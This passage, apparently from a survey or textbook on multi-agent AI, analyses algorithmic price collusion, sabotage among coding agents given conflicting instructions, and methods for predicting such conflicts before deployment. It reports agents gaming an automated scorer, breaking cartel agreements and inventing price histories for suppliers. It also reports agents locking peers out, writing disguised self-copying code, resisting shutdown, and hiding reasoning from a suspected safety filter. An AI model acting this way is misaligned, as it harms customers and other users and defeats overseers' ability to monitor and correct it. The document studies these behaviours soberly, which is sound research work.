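| 2 | 1/2 | 2 rounds |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3 rounds |
| 4 | 3/4 | 4 rounds |
| 8 | 7/8 | 15 rounds |

Collusion becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, because each seller has a smaller share of the market to lose and can take more from its rivals by undercutting them. But a discount factor of 0.9 is low for sellers that can change their prices every day. If sellers value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, even eight of them can sustain collusion. Collusion is also harder when sellers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so a seller that reasons ahead will cut its price then. Its rivals can foresee this and cut one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

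Sharing rewards, which helps agents out of ordinary social dilemmas, makes collusion easier. If each seller puts a weight of w on every other seller's profit, the threshold becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)·(1 − w).

With three sellers and a weight of 1/2, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. This makes it easier for the sellers to collude at the expense of customers, whose losses are not in the formula. Rewarding each seller for its lead over the others' average makes the weight −1/(n − 1) and raises the threshold to 1, so no cartel can last.

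### High prices without an agreement

The threshold shows when a cartel can last, but not whether learning agents will form one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, which works like a deep Q-network but keeps its estimates of future reward in a table. In the main experiments, two sellers with slightly different products could not exchange messages, and each chose among 15 prices based on what both had charged in the previous round. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means keeping prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

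Calvano and colleagues then forced one of the trained sellers to cut its price for a round. The other seller cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The price war usually cost the first seller more than it had gained from the cut. The sellers had learned a temporary punishment much like the ones in the table, without anyone designing it.

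High prices can also result from incomplete learning. A Q-learning seller experiments less and less during training. If it last tried a low price while its rival's price was also low, it will have recorded low prices as unprofitable, and it may never try one again and correct that estimate. Two such sellers can get stuck at high prices without any strategy for keeping them high. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that poor exploration can produce what looks like collusion.

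The forced price cuts are the best evidence against the view that the sellers had simply failed to learn the advantage of undercutting. A seller that had overlooked this advantage would have no reason to punish a rival for cutting its price and then raise its own price again. Calvano and colleagues also found lower prices among sellers that cared less about the future, as expected if collusion depends on valuing future profits enough. But their later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?*, accepts that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible, and that the result depends on how the algorithms explore. Researchers therefore cannot infer collusion from high prices alone and have to test how sellers respond when one of them cuts its price.

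### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach prices above the competitive level without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, since their training text already covers price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on GPT-4 set prices in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents saw past prices and profits and kept notes on their plans, but could not communicate. Within 300 rounds they were charging more than competitive sellers would.

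Small changes in the instructions affected how far the agents' prices rose above the competitive price. Agents whose instructions reminded them that a lower price usually sells more units charged less than the others, but still more than the competitive price. The agents that charged the most wrote more about avoiding price wars. Neither set of instructions mentioned collusion, so a company that asks its agents only for long-run profit could end up with agents that collude.

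Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they could message one another privately, they began to collude almost at once. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on which products each would sell. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

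Anthropic calls both results collusion. The agreed price floors clearly qualify, but matching prices alone do not show collusion, because intense competition also produces them. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, three or more sellers with a cost of 10.00 should all end up charging 10.00 or 10.01. Such competition would not explain matching at 15.00. Anthropic does not report the level of the matched prices, how customers chose, which models took part or how many times the experiment was run. The agents may also have matched prices because copies of one model reason alike, which Anthropic documents in other experiments.

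Hiding the public board would test this last explanation, since agents that merely reason alike would still charge the same price without it. If the prices drifted apart, the next step would be to force one seller to undercut the others and watch how they respond, as Calvano and colleagues did. Sellers that matched the cut and kept their prices low would be competing. A brief price war followed by a return to high prices would be much stronger evidence of collusion.

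### A price floor that lasted until the next price change

Andon Labs is a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a single model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each has its own score.

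In the July 2026 Arena, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, the agents knew that their rivals were AI agents but not which models, since each used a human alias. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch on one episode in which all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

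A small calculation shows why this pays. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day from the cheapest machine and divide equally when prices are the same. Sol's daily profit is then:

| Prices | Sol's bottles | Profit per bottle | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at $2.15 | 30 | $0.65 | $19.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, the others at $2.15 | 90 | $0.64 | $57.60 |
| All at $2.14 | 30 | $0.64 | $19.20 |
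| All at $1.50 | 30 | $0 | $0 |

Sol gains $38.10 on the first day by undercutting its rivals by a cent. Its profit per bottle falls so little that 1.6 per cent more sales would make up for it, so the cut could pay off even if most customers ignored the difference. If the rivals respond with a price war at cost, Sol loses $19.50 a day and its gain is gone in two days. If they only match its price, Sol loses 30 cents a day and the gain lasts 127 days, so matching is a very weak punishment for such a small cut.

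Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. The loss of sales suggests that customers in the simulation respond strongly to price, as the calculation assumes. The next seller to cut its price, to $2.13, would have made the same one-day gain, so matching does not stop the price from falling towards cost.

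Opus 5 also tried to enforce prices more selectively. According to Inc. Russia, it began selling wholesale to its rivals and offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It threatened those who refused with a price war. Withdrawing a discount hurts one rival without lowering anyone else's profits, so it costs a wholesaler less than punishing a rival by cutting its own prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning, in an earlier simulation, to make a competitor dependent on its supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

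### Scores, runs and instructions

Many reports of the July Arena present a single-player result as a competitive one. On Andon Labs' own leaderboard, $11,181.87 is Opus 5's average balance in the single-player version, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also attributes the figure to the competitive test.

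Sol seems to have finished slightly ahead in the Arena. TechFeed, summarising an article in RuntimeWire, gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. These figures are second-hand, but even TechRepublic notes that Sol won. The mix-up matters because readers could conclude that breaking promises led to a record, when Opus 5, which reportedly broke the most agreements, came second.

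The single-player leaderboard averages five runs per model, while Opus 5 played six Arena games. A later chart in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows the same $11,182 for Opus 5, but its caption refers to six runs per model, so the company's pages are inconsistent about the number of single-player runs.

According to press reports, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across the six Arena games, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These totals don't measure how likely each model was to break an agreement. A model that breaks 11 of 20 agreements is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. Andon Labs says that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games, so it probably made many agreements. Inc. Russia also reports that the researchers regard the benchmark as a source of individual observations, too limited to rank the models' reliability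 with confidence.

How to interpret the agents' behaviour depends on their instructions. In the single-player test, Andon Labs tells the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and says it will be judged solely on its balance at the end of the year. TechRepublic describes a different goal for the Arena, which is to make more money than the other models. An agent trying to maximise its own balance is indifferent to its rivals' profits and can gain from a cartel whose members keep to the agreement. An agent trying only to be ahead of its rivals gains nothing from a price floor that everyone respects, so its only reason to propose one is to break it. Sol's behaviour fits the second goal very well, but the calculation above shows that it also fits the first.

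Neither goal included customers' interests, and nobody in the simulation represented them. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards price floors and dividing up the products anyway. A real seller would also have to weigh the chance of a fine. Inc. Russia reports that the agents knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated the law as part of the setting.

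### Models that turned collusion down

Models differ in how readily they collude in the same kind of market. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. When Opus 4.8 later competed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, only Fable 5 proposed collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

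In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games, and Andon Labs found that none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it also invented price histories to get better terms from suppliers. Refusing to fix prices therefore seems to be a fairly specific habit, which a developer could train without making the model more truthful elsewhere.

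GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average balance of $10,530, followed by Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three averages are above the reported July balances, so these models did not need a cartel to make money. They were different models from the July ones, though, and may have bought more cheaply or chosen better products.

The contrast between July and September does not isolate the effect of Opus 5.5's refusals either, because all three players had changed and a cartel also depends on the other sellers. Putting Opus 5 in a game with GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 would show whether it still proposes price floors and whether the other two accept them. Andon Labs could also compare the prices themselves, because sellers that reject every agreement may still keep prices high by watching one another's machines.

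## Sabotage and truces between agents with incompatible instructions

The sellers in the vending-machine games knew from the start that they had rivals. Language-model agents can also come into conflict during ordinary work, when different people give them incompatible instructions. Nobody has trained these agents for such conflicts, and no reward changes their behaviour during them. They rely on general habits, such as persisting with a task, and the other agents have the same habits.

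### Three languages for one backend

Anthropic staged such a conflict in an experiment published in August 2026, prompted by behaviour it had seen in real use. Each episode had three instances of the same Claude model, each with its own virtual machine and working through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write code and run commands. A fourth machine held the Python backend of a web service, the part that runs on a server. Every agent had to migrate this backend from Python, but each to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

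The situation is partly zero-sum because only one language can be chosen, but every agent needs a working backend. Suppose a working backend is worth 1 to each agent, and having it in the agent's own language is worth another 1. If two agents compete, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, so the common part is 1.5 and the opposed part is 0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser. A change of winner affects only the opposed part. If the agents never stop undoing each other's work, both get 0 and the common part is lost.

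However, the agents' instructions named a language, and an agent that takes its instructions literally places no value on a working backend written in another agent's language. Its payoff is 0 whether it gives way or the fight never ends, so it loses nothing by continuing to fight.

Suppose an agent values a working backend at v, plus 1 if it is in the agent's own language. Under a truce, a human picks one of the three languages at random, which is worth v + 1/3 to each agent. A fight has a one-in-four chance of never being settled, which leaves no working backend. If it is settled, the agent wins with probability p, so fighting is worth 3/4·(v + p).

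| Value of a working backend, v | Fighting is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | never better |

Three equally strong agents each win a third of settled fights, so all would do better with a truce, even if they care only about their own language. They may still fight if they overrate their chances, don't trust the others to keep a truce, or don't realise there is anyone to make a truce with. Anthropic gave its agents no such payoffs, so the table illustrates the incentives and does not predict how often agents fight.

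### From interference to sabotage

An agent that doesn't know about the others notices only that its program has stopped or its files have changed. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was impeding them on purpose, and began to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. Defence and attack are hard to tell apart here. For example, a script that keeps restoring the Rust version also keeps removing the TypeScript version, which the TypeScript agent will see as an attack.

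The sabotage became more aggressive as the episodes went on. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. This behaviour is adversarial, because locking out another agent helps only if that agent is an obstacle. But it still serves the agent's own task, as firing the beam does in Gathering.

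Coding agents often interfere with each other by accident. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tested agents that worked in parallel without seeing each other's changes. In its artificial tasks, telling an agent what had changed cut the average number of failures caused by interference from 2.50 to 0.04. In a test with modified code from Django, a widely used web framework, GPT-5.5 agents without this information caused failures in 105 of 108 runs. But 72 runs on real pairs of changes showed no interference, so the problem may be much rarer in ordinary projects.

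An agent can also suspect interference without retaliating. *Relic* (2026) recounts a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its subagents, the agents working under it. It responded by giving its research advisers read-only instructions. This protected the code without destroying anyone's work, and would have done little harm if the suspicion had been wrong.

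Information alone could not have resolved the conflict over the backend, because no version of the code could satisfy all the agents migrating it to three different languages. By talking, they could learn only that they needed to negotiate. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), two coding agents also start out knowing only their own requirements, but one final version of the code can satisfy both, and they can find it by talking.

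### Truces, lockouts and a biased tournament

Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one of the three agents locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining episodes were unsettled after four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

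The 98 per cent figure describes how the conflicts ended and is weak evidence of how peaceful they were. Mythos 5 agents sabotaged one another too. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often succeeded in locking others out before they resolved the conflict productively. It concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative, since a more capable agent can also sabotage others sooner.

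The agents' assigned goals do not easily explain why some restored their rivals' access. An agent that has locked out its rivals has won, and letting them back in can only reduce its chance of delivering the language its user asked for. The agents that made peace seem to have realised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then removed their malicious code, wrote apologies and asked a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

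In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead held a tournament to choose the language with the best performance. All three gained from having a way to settle the dispute, but they had opposing interests in how performance was measured. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to "be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the backend gracefully.

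This outcome was peaceful but not obviously fair. The Rust agent pursued its own goal at the others' expense and hid its reason for preferring certain criteria. The losing agents gave up their users' instructions under a rule the agents had negotiated among themselves. If agents call a truce by stopping to ask a human, the users decide whether to give up their instructions. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both cases, so the 98 per cent figure doesn't show how often the users had a say.

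### How far the result generalises

With 120 episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the main figure runs from about 94 to 99.5 per cent, but this accounts only for chance variation between repeats of the same scenario. Anthropic tested one kind of task, with three agents and a choice that allowed no compromise. If the agents could have split the backend into separate services, for example, each might have used its own language.

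All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, and such copies can make very similar choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. Similar reasoning could help agents reach a truce, which needs everyone's agreement. If each agent is willing to accept a truce with probability 0.9, three agents that always decide alike will reach one in 90 per cent of episodes, compared with 73 per cent if they decide independently. Similar reasoning can also do harm, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, where Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

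The agents had broad permissions on the shared machine. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that it could revoke the others' access, and weighed the harm to "real colleagues" against an endless fight. An agent without those permissions could not have ended the conflict this way, so the share of episodes settled by force depends as much on the permissions as on the models.

Anthropic was also testing only its own models, and it chose the scenario and defined the outcomes. Every model resorted to sabotage, so the results are not entirely flattering to Anthropic, but its newer models ranked ahead of its older ones.

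Anthropic suggests that success depends on whether a model considers other agents' information and goals, and whether it will stop and defer to a human when its instructions conflict. The experiment did not vary either factor, but another Anthropic test offers some support for the first. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and could find the better one only if members recognised that they had facts the others lacked. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. But Mythos 5 is stronger in many ways, so its truces may have a different cause.

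### A fight that nobody staged

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports that monitoring of the company's internal traffic found agents shutting down one another's processes. This was rarer than other misbehaviour found in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. According to a passage of the card quoted by a reader on Hacker News, Anthropic observed one such case among Mythos 5 agents that were solving mathematics problems. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

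Although these agents' instructions were compatible, since one agent's solution to a mathematics problem doesn't rule out another's, the agents competed for resources. Agents that learn from rewards do the same when apples are scarce, but these agents had no training in such a contest. Some wrongly thought that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping them, so they began to disguise their wording. Other agents were in fact stopping them, which the disguised wording did nothing to prevent.

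The case confirms that such fights can happen outside a staged test, but a single accident can't show how often they occur when agents share a machine.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Agents with separate tasks can also cooperate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

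These agents' interests conflicted far less than those of the agents migrating the backend. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted a general way to get a pass from the automated scorer. One agent's pass did not reduce another's chances, and a method that worked for one might work for all. They shared findings freely, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

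Some agents went further and ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could give the others useful information. Other agents recruited them, usually choosing ones with little of their working budget left. One agent agreed to such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds. The first agent appears to have gone ahead.

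Such a sacrifice may require only a little concern for others. Suppose an experiment eliminates an agent's chance q of passing but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others gain three passes on average, so the experiment is worthwhile to the agent if the weight w it places on each other agent's reward exceeds q/3. This threshold is 1/6 for an agent with an even chance of passing and 1/150 for one with a 2 per cent chance. This fits the reasoning of the volunteers, several of whom noted that they had little left to lose. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment cancelled its own attempt because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

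The agents probably cooperated more out of shared self-interest than altruism. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the largest joint effort at its peak, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and a wish to help peers or the group in 21. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read the records, and they warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

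Agents in the group also clashed over shared files. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" to control who could change them, but some agents ignored these. When one agent found its files overwritten despite a hold, it suspected a reckless or malicious peer, much as Anthropic's agents did. It decided to restore the files and post a veto on the message board. Another group handled a similar problem more smoothly. Before replacing a colleague's missing file, an agent announced a countdown during which anyone could object. Nobody did, and the file's owner later thanked it.

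### Did training make them cooperate?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson connects both kinds of behaviour to training. OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents under another agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson expects fully cooperative training to encourage collusion, and competitive training to encourage conflict and exploitation. If developers reward each agent for appearing to contribute to a group, he expects agents to claim credit for others' work and hide their own methods from their peers. He also thinks eagerness to complete a task can cause conflict even in settings meant to be cooperative, which fits the accident with the mathematics problems.

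Anderson's review also covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. In the third incident, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for Claude subagents. That case is weak evidence about spontaneous cooperation, because people assigned the work. He selected prominent incidents, so they show what can go wrong but not how common it is.

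The best evidence that competitive training has an effect comes from Claude's behaviour in the vending-machine games. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed Claude's lies, cartels and threats there partly to training meant to make it resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left such training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels, so the behaviour did not disappear completely, but a reduction would also support Anderson's argument.

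In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses about the sacrifices. Models may give in to pressure because their training makes them agreeable. They may imitate the many examples of solidarity in human writing. Or they may have learned in training with shared rewards that the group's success matters more than their own. The first two should also apply to Claude, yet Claude agents still fought over the backend. At most, those two can explain why an agent yields once others ask it to.

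### Simulated worlds as weaker evidence

The Bloomberg report *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes Emergence World 2, a 16-day open-ended simulation by the start-up Emergence. Different models ran seven identical simulated domains, and the researchers introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. Agents lied, stole, accepted false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" another agent. An earlier version of the experiment in May also produced destructive behaviour.

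This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiment because many things changed at once. If each domain ran only once, a difference between two models could be due to chance. The staged shocks may have caused much of the conflict, and measuring how much would require a domain without them. Barkley gives examples but no rates. Emergence sells tools for building AI applications, so it benefits from attention to what agents do.

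Agents were more cautious in a more controlled study, *The Troy Moment* (2026). Groups of coding agents faced a test that no correct repair could pass, and they typically rechecked their peers' claims before acting on them. Agents can check a claim about code by running the code, but a rumour in a simulated town may be harder to check.

Sage, a non-profit, runs a similar open-ended project called the AI Village. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* reports that its agents bickered and snapped orders at one another, but also collaborated when they should have competed. These too are anecdotes, but they show that telling agents to compete doesn't always make them do it.

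### What decides between conflict and cooperation

Mythos 5 agents fought over a directory, made truces over a backend and coordinated across test runs, so the choice of model alone cannot determine whether agents fight or cooperate. The cases differ most clearly in whether one agent's success hinders another's. The backend could have only one language and the mathematics agents shared limited resources, but any number of OpenAI's agents could have passed the test. This comparison is loose because the developers, tasks and numbers of agents also differed.

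Communication matters too, but its effect depends on what agents stand to gain from it. OpenAI's agents could post a complaint on a board that all of them read, while Anthropic's agents first had to discover that other agents were present. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that even non-binding messages can stabilize repeated games in which one agent may gain at the other's expense. But sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment used a private channel to collude, and Bhandary and colleagues concluded from their sustainability game that communication reshapes conflict and doesn't simply reduce it.

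A dispute is easier to settle when the agents can agree on whose work comes first. In *MPAC* (2026), two Claude agents, one responsible for security and the other for code quality, wanted to edit the same files. Each was asked separately through a channel designed for such conflicts, and both answered that the urgent security fix should go first. This was a single demonstration with an easy answer, and both agents could eventually finish their work. Nothing in the instructions of Anthropic's three agents made Rust more urgent than Go, so only someone with authority over all three could have set the priority.

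An agreement between agents may also lapse when one of them is replaced. *Relic* points out that if two agents agree on rules for shared code and a third then replaces one of them, the new agent doesn't automatically know about the agreement. A new agent with the original instruction to migrate the backend to Go could therefore restart a conflict its predecessor had settled, unless the truce is recorded where it will look and its permissions stop it from overwriting the others' work.

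## Predicting competitive behaviour before deployment

Anthropic learned how its agents would fight over a backend by setting up that conflict in a test. Developers can also look for problems earlier, by working out what agents could gain from harming one another or by training agents together in a simulator. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. A test of one agent may reveal a habit that would matter among rivals, such as inventing price histories, but it can't show how the rivals would respond. Yet apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation of behaviour, Vending-Bench Arena, in the system cards that developers publish with new models.

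### Inspecting the incentives

The easiest method needs only the reward rule and a list of what each agent can do. The developer asks who gains from whose loss, what is scarce, and who can harm whom. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Tables are scarce, so keeping the user's options open harms the restaurants and other diners. The assistant is competing without aiming to hurt anyone, and a developer could predict the problem from the booking rules alone. A cancellation fee would remove the incentive if it exceeded the value of keeping one more option open.

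Checking that each agent faithfully serves its own user would miss this problem, because the assistant in the example does exactly what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still conflict when those people's interests diverge.

Their report can also be used as a checklist. It sorts failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although their designers wanted them to compete. It then lists seven risk factors, each of which can lead to more than one of these failures. The questions in the table are one way to apply these factors.

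| Risk factor | Question to ask before deployment |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | What does one agent know that another has to take on trust? |
| Network effects | How far can one agent's error or bad instruction spread? |
| Selection pressures | Do training or customers favour agents that beat others? |
| Destabilising dynamics | Can agents that adapt to one another set off a feedback loop? |
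| Commitment and trust | Can agents make promises, or threats, that others will believe? |
| Emergent agency | Could several harmless agents together do something none could do alone? |
| Multi-agent security | What could an attacker reach through one compromised agent? |

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. Their definition of conflict also leaves out one-sided exploitation, because it counts an outcome as conflict only if some agent could do better without any other doing worse. Two drivers who crash in a game of Chicken meet this definition, but a driver who always gives way to one who never does is not in conflict, because no other outcome would help either driver without hurting the other. Developers worried about such exploitation have to check for it separately.

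An incentive to harm others doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to do it. The games Gathering and Wolfpack can produce the same type of payoff matrix, yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Inspecting the payoffs also misses any action that nobody thought to list, such as riding on top of a box, which agents learned to do in a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

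### Building a payoff matrix from trained policies

Many situations are too complicated to describe in a table of rewards but simple enough to simulate. Empirical game-theoretic analysis builds the table from the simulations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method back more than twenty years, to studies of auctions and online markets. In its current form it has five steps:

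1. Train a few policies for each agent, or write them by hand.
2. Play the policies against one another many times in the simulator.
3. Enter the average rewards in an empirical payoff matrix.
4. Solve the matrix, usually by finding a Nash equilibrium.
5. Train a new policy for each agent against the solution, add it to the matrix, and repeat until new policies bring no worthwhile gain.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used deep reinforcement learning for the last step and called the whole procedure policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It starts with policies that act at random. In each round, one agent learns while the others' policies stay fixed, as when training an adversarial policy. The solution is often a mixture of policies, so the learner plays against opponents drawn at random from it. Lanctot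 and colleagues warn that a learner trained only against an equilibrium can become too specialised, so they give every earlier policy at least a small chance of appearing.

Suppose the procedure has produced two policies for self-driving cars at a junction, a peaceful one that gives way and an aggressive one that doesn't. The average rewards turn out to be those of Chicken: 3 each if both are peaceful, 1 for the peaceful car and 4 for the aggressive one if they differ, and 0 each if both are aggressive. If a share x of the cars is aggressive, the average rewards against a random car are

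aggressive: 4·(1 − x) + 0·x = 4 − 4x

peaceful: 3·(1 − x) + 1·x = 3 − 2x

The two are equal when x is one half. To find out whether a population would settle there, researchers use replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which policies that earn more than average become more common:

dx/dt = x·(aggressive reward − average reward) = x·(1 − x)·(1 − 2x)

Now suppose that two aggressive cars each get −2 when they clash. The aggressive reward becomes 4 − 6x, and the last factor in the equation becomes 1 − 4x. The table compares the two cases.

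| Share of aggressive cars | Aggressive reward | Peaceful reward | Rate of change | Rate of change if a clash costs each car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.8 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.09 | −0.38 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.07 | −0.23 |

In the original game, aggression spreads when fewer than half the cars are aggressive and declines when more than half are, so a share of one half is stable. When clashes do more damage, the stable share is one quarter. The share of encounters that end in a clash falls from 25 per cent to about 6, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.5. Making clashes more damaging can therefore leave everyone better off, provided the cars have time to adapt.

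The method needs a simulator and a great many games. If the reward in a single game can lie anywhere in a range of width c, one of the bounds that Wellman and colleagues discuss gives the number of games that each pairing needs:

m = c²·ln(2k/0.05)/(2e²)

After m games, there is a 95 per cent chance that all k averages in the matrix lie within e of their true values. In Chicken, c and k are both 4. Switching policies changes the payoff by 1, so the averages show which policy is better if each is off by less than 0.5. Playing 163 games per pairing gives at least a 95 per cent chance of that accuracy. If switching changed the payoff by only 0.1, the same confidence would take more than 16,000 games per pairing.

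Simulations can also be slow. In a supply-chain market that Wellman and colleagues describe, a single game took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, the three pairings in the Chicken example would take one processor almost five months. The number of possible combinations also grows with the number of agents. Ten interchangeable agents choosing among ten policies can form 92,378 combinations, far too many to simulate in full.

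Researchers can simplify a game with many agents by grouping them. One player in the simplified game stands for a single agent, and each of the others stands for a large group that acts alike. Wellman and colleagues cite a study that used four or six such players to analyse financial markets with up to 216 traders. The grouping error was small compared with the ordinary variation in the results, but Wellman and colleagues warn that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

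### Sweeps and Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix describes only one version of an environment. In a parameter sweep, researchers change a setting step by step, rebuild and solve the matrix each time, and record how the solution changes. In the junction example, if each car loses k in a clash, the stable share of aggressive cars is 1/(2 + k). Early increases in k have the largest effect. The share falls from one half to one quarter as k rises from 0 to 2, but k has to reach 8 before the share falls to one tenth.

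Wellman and colleagues describe a sweep across 36 versions of a financial market, half of them with a trader who tries to manipulate prices. In a supply-chain tournament, agents had been buying far too many parts, so researchers used another sweep to test whether higher storage costs would stop them. Purchases fell as the cost rose, but no cost the researchers considered reasonable solved the problem. A sweep like this can keep a designer from making a rule change that wouldn't work. It has to include enough values, because behaviour may change abruptly between two of them, as it did when agents in Commons Harvest put more weight on one another's rewards.

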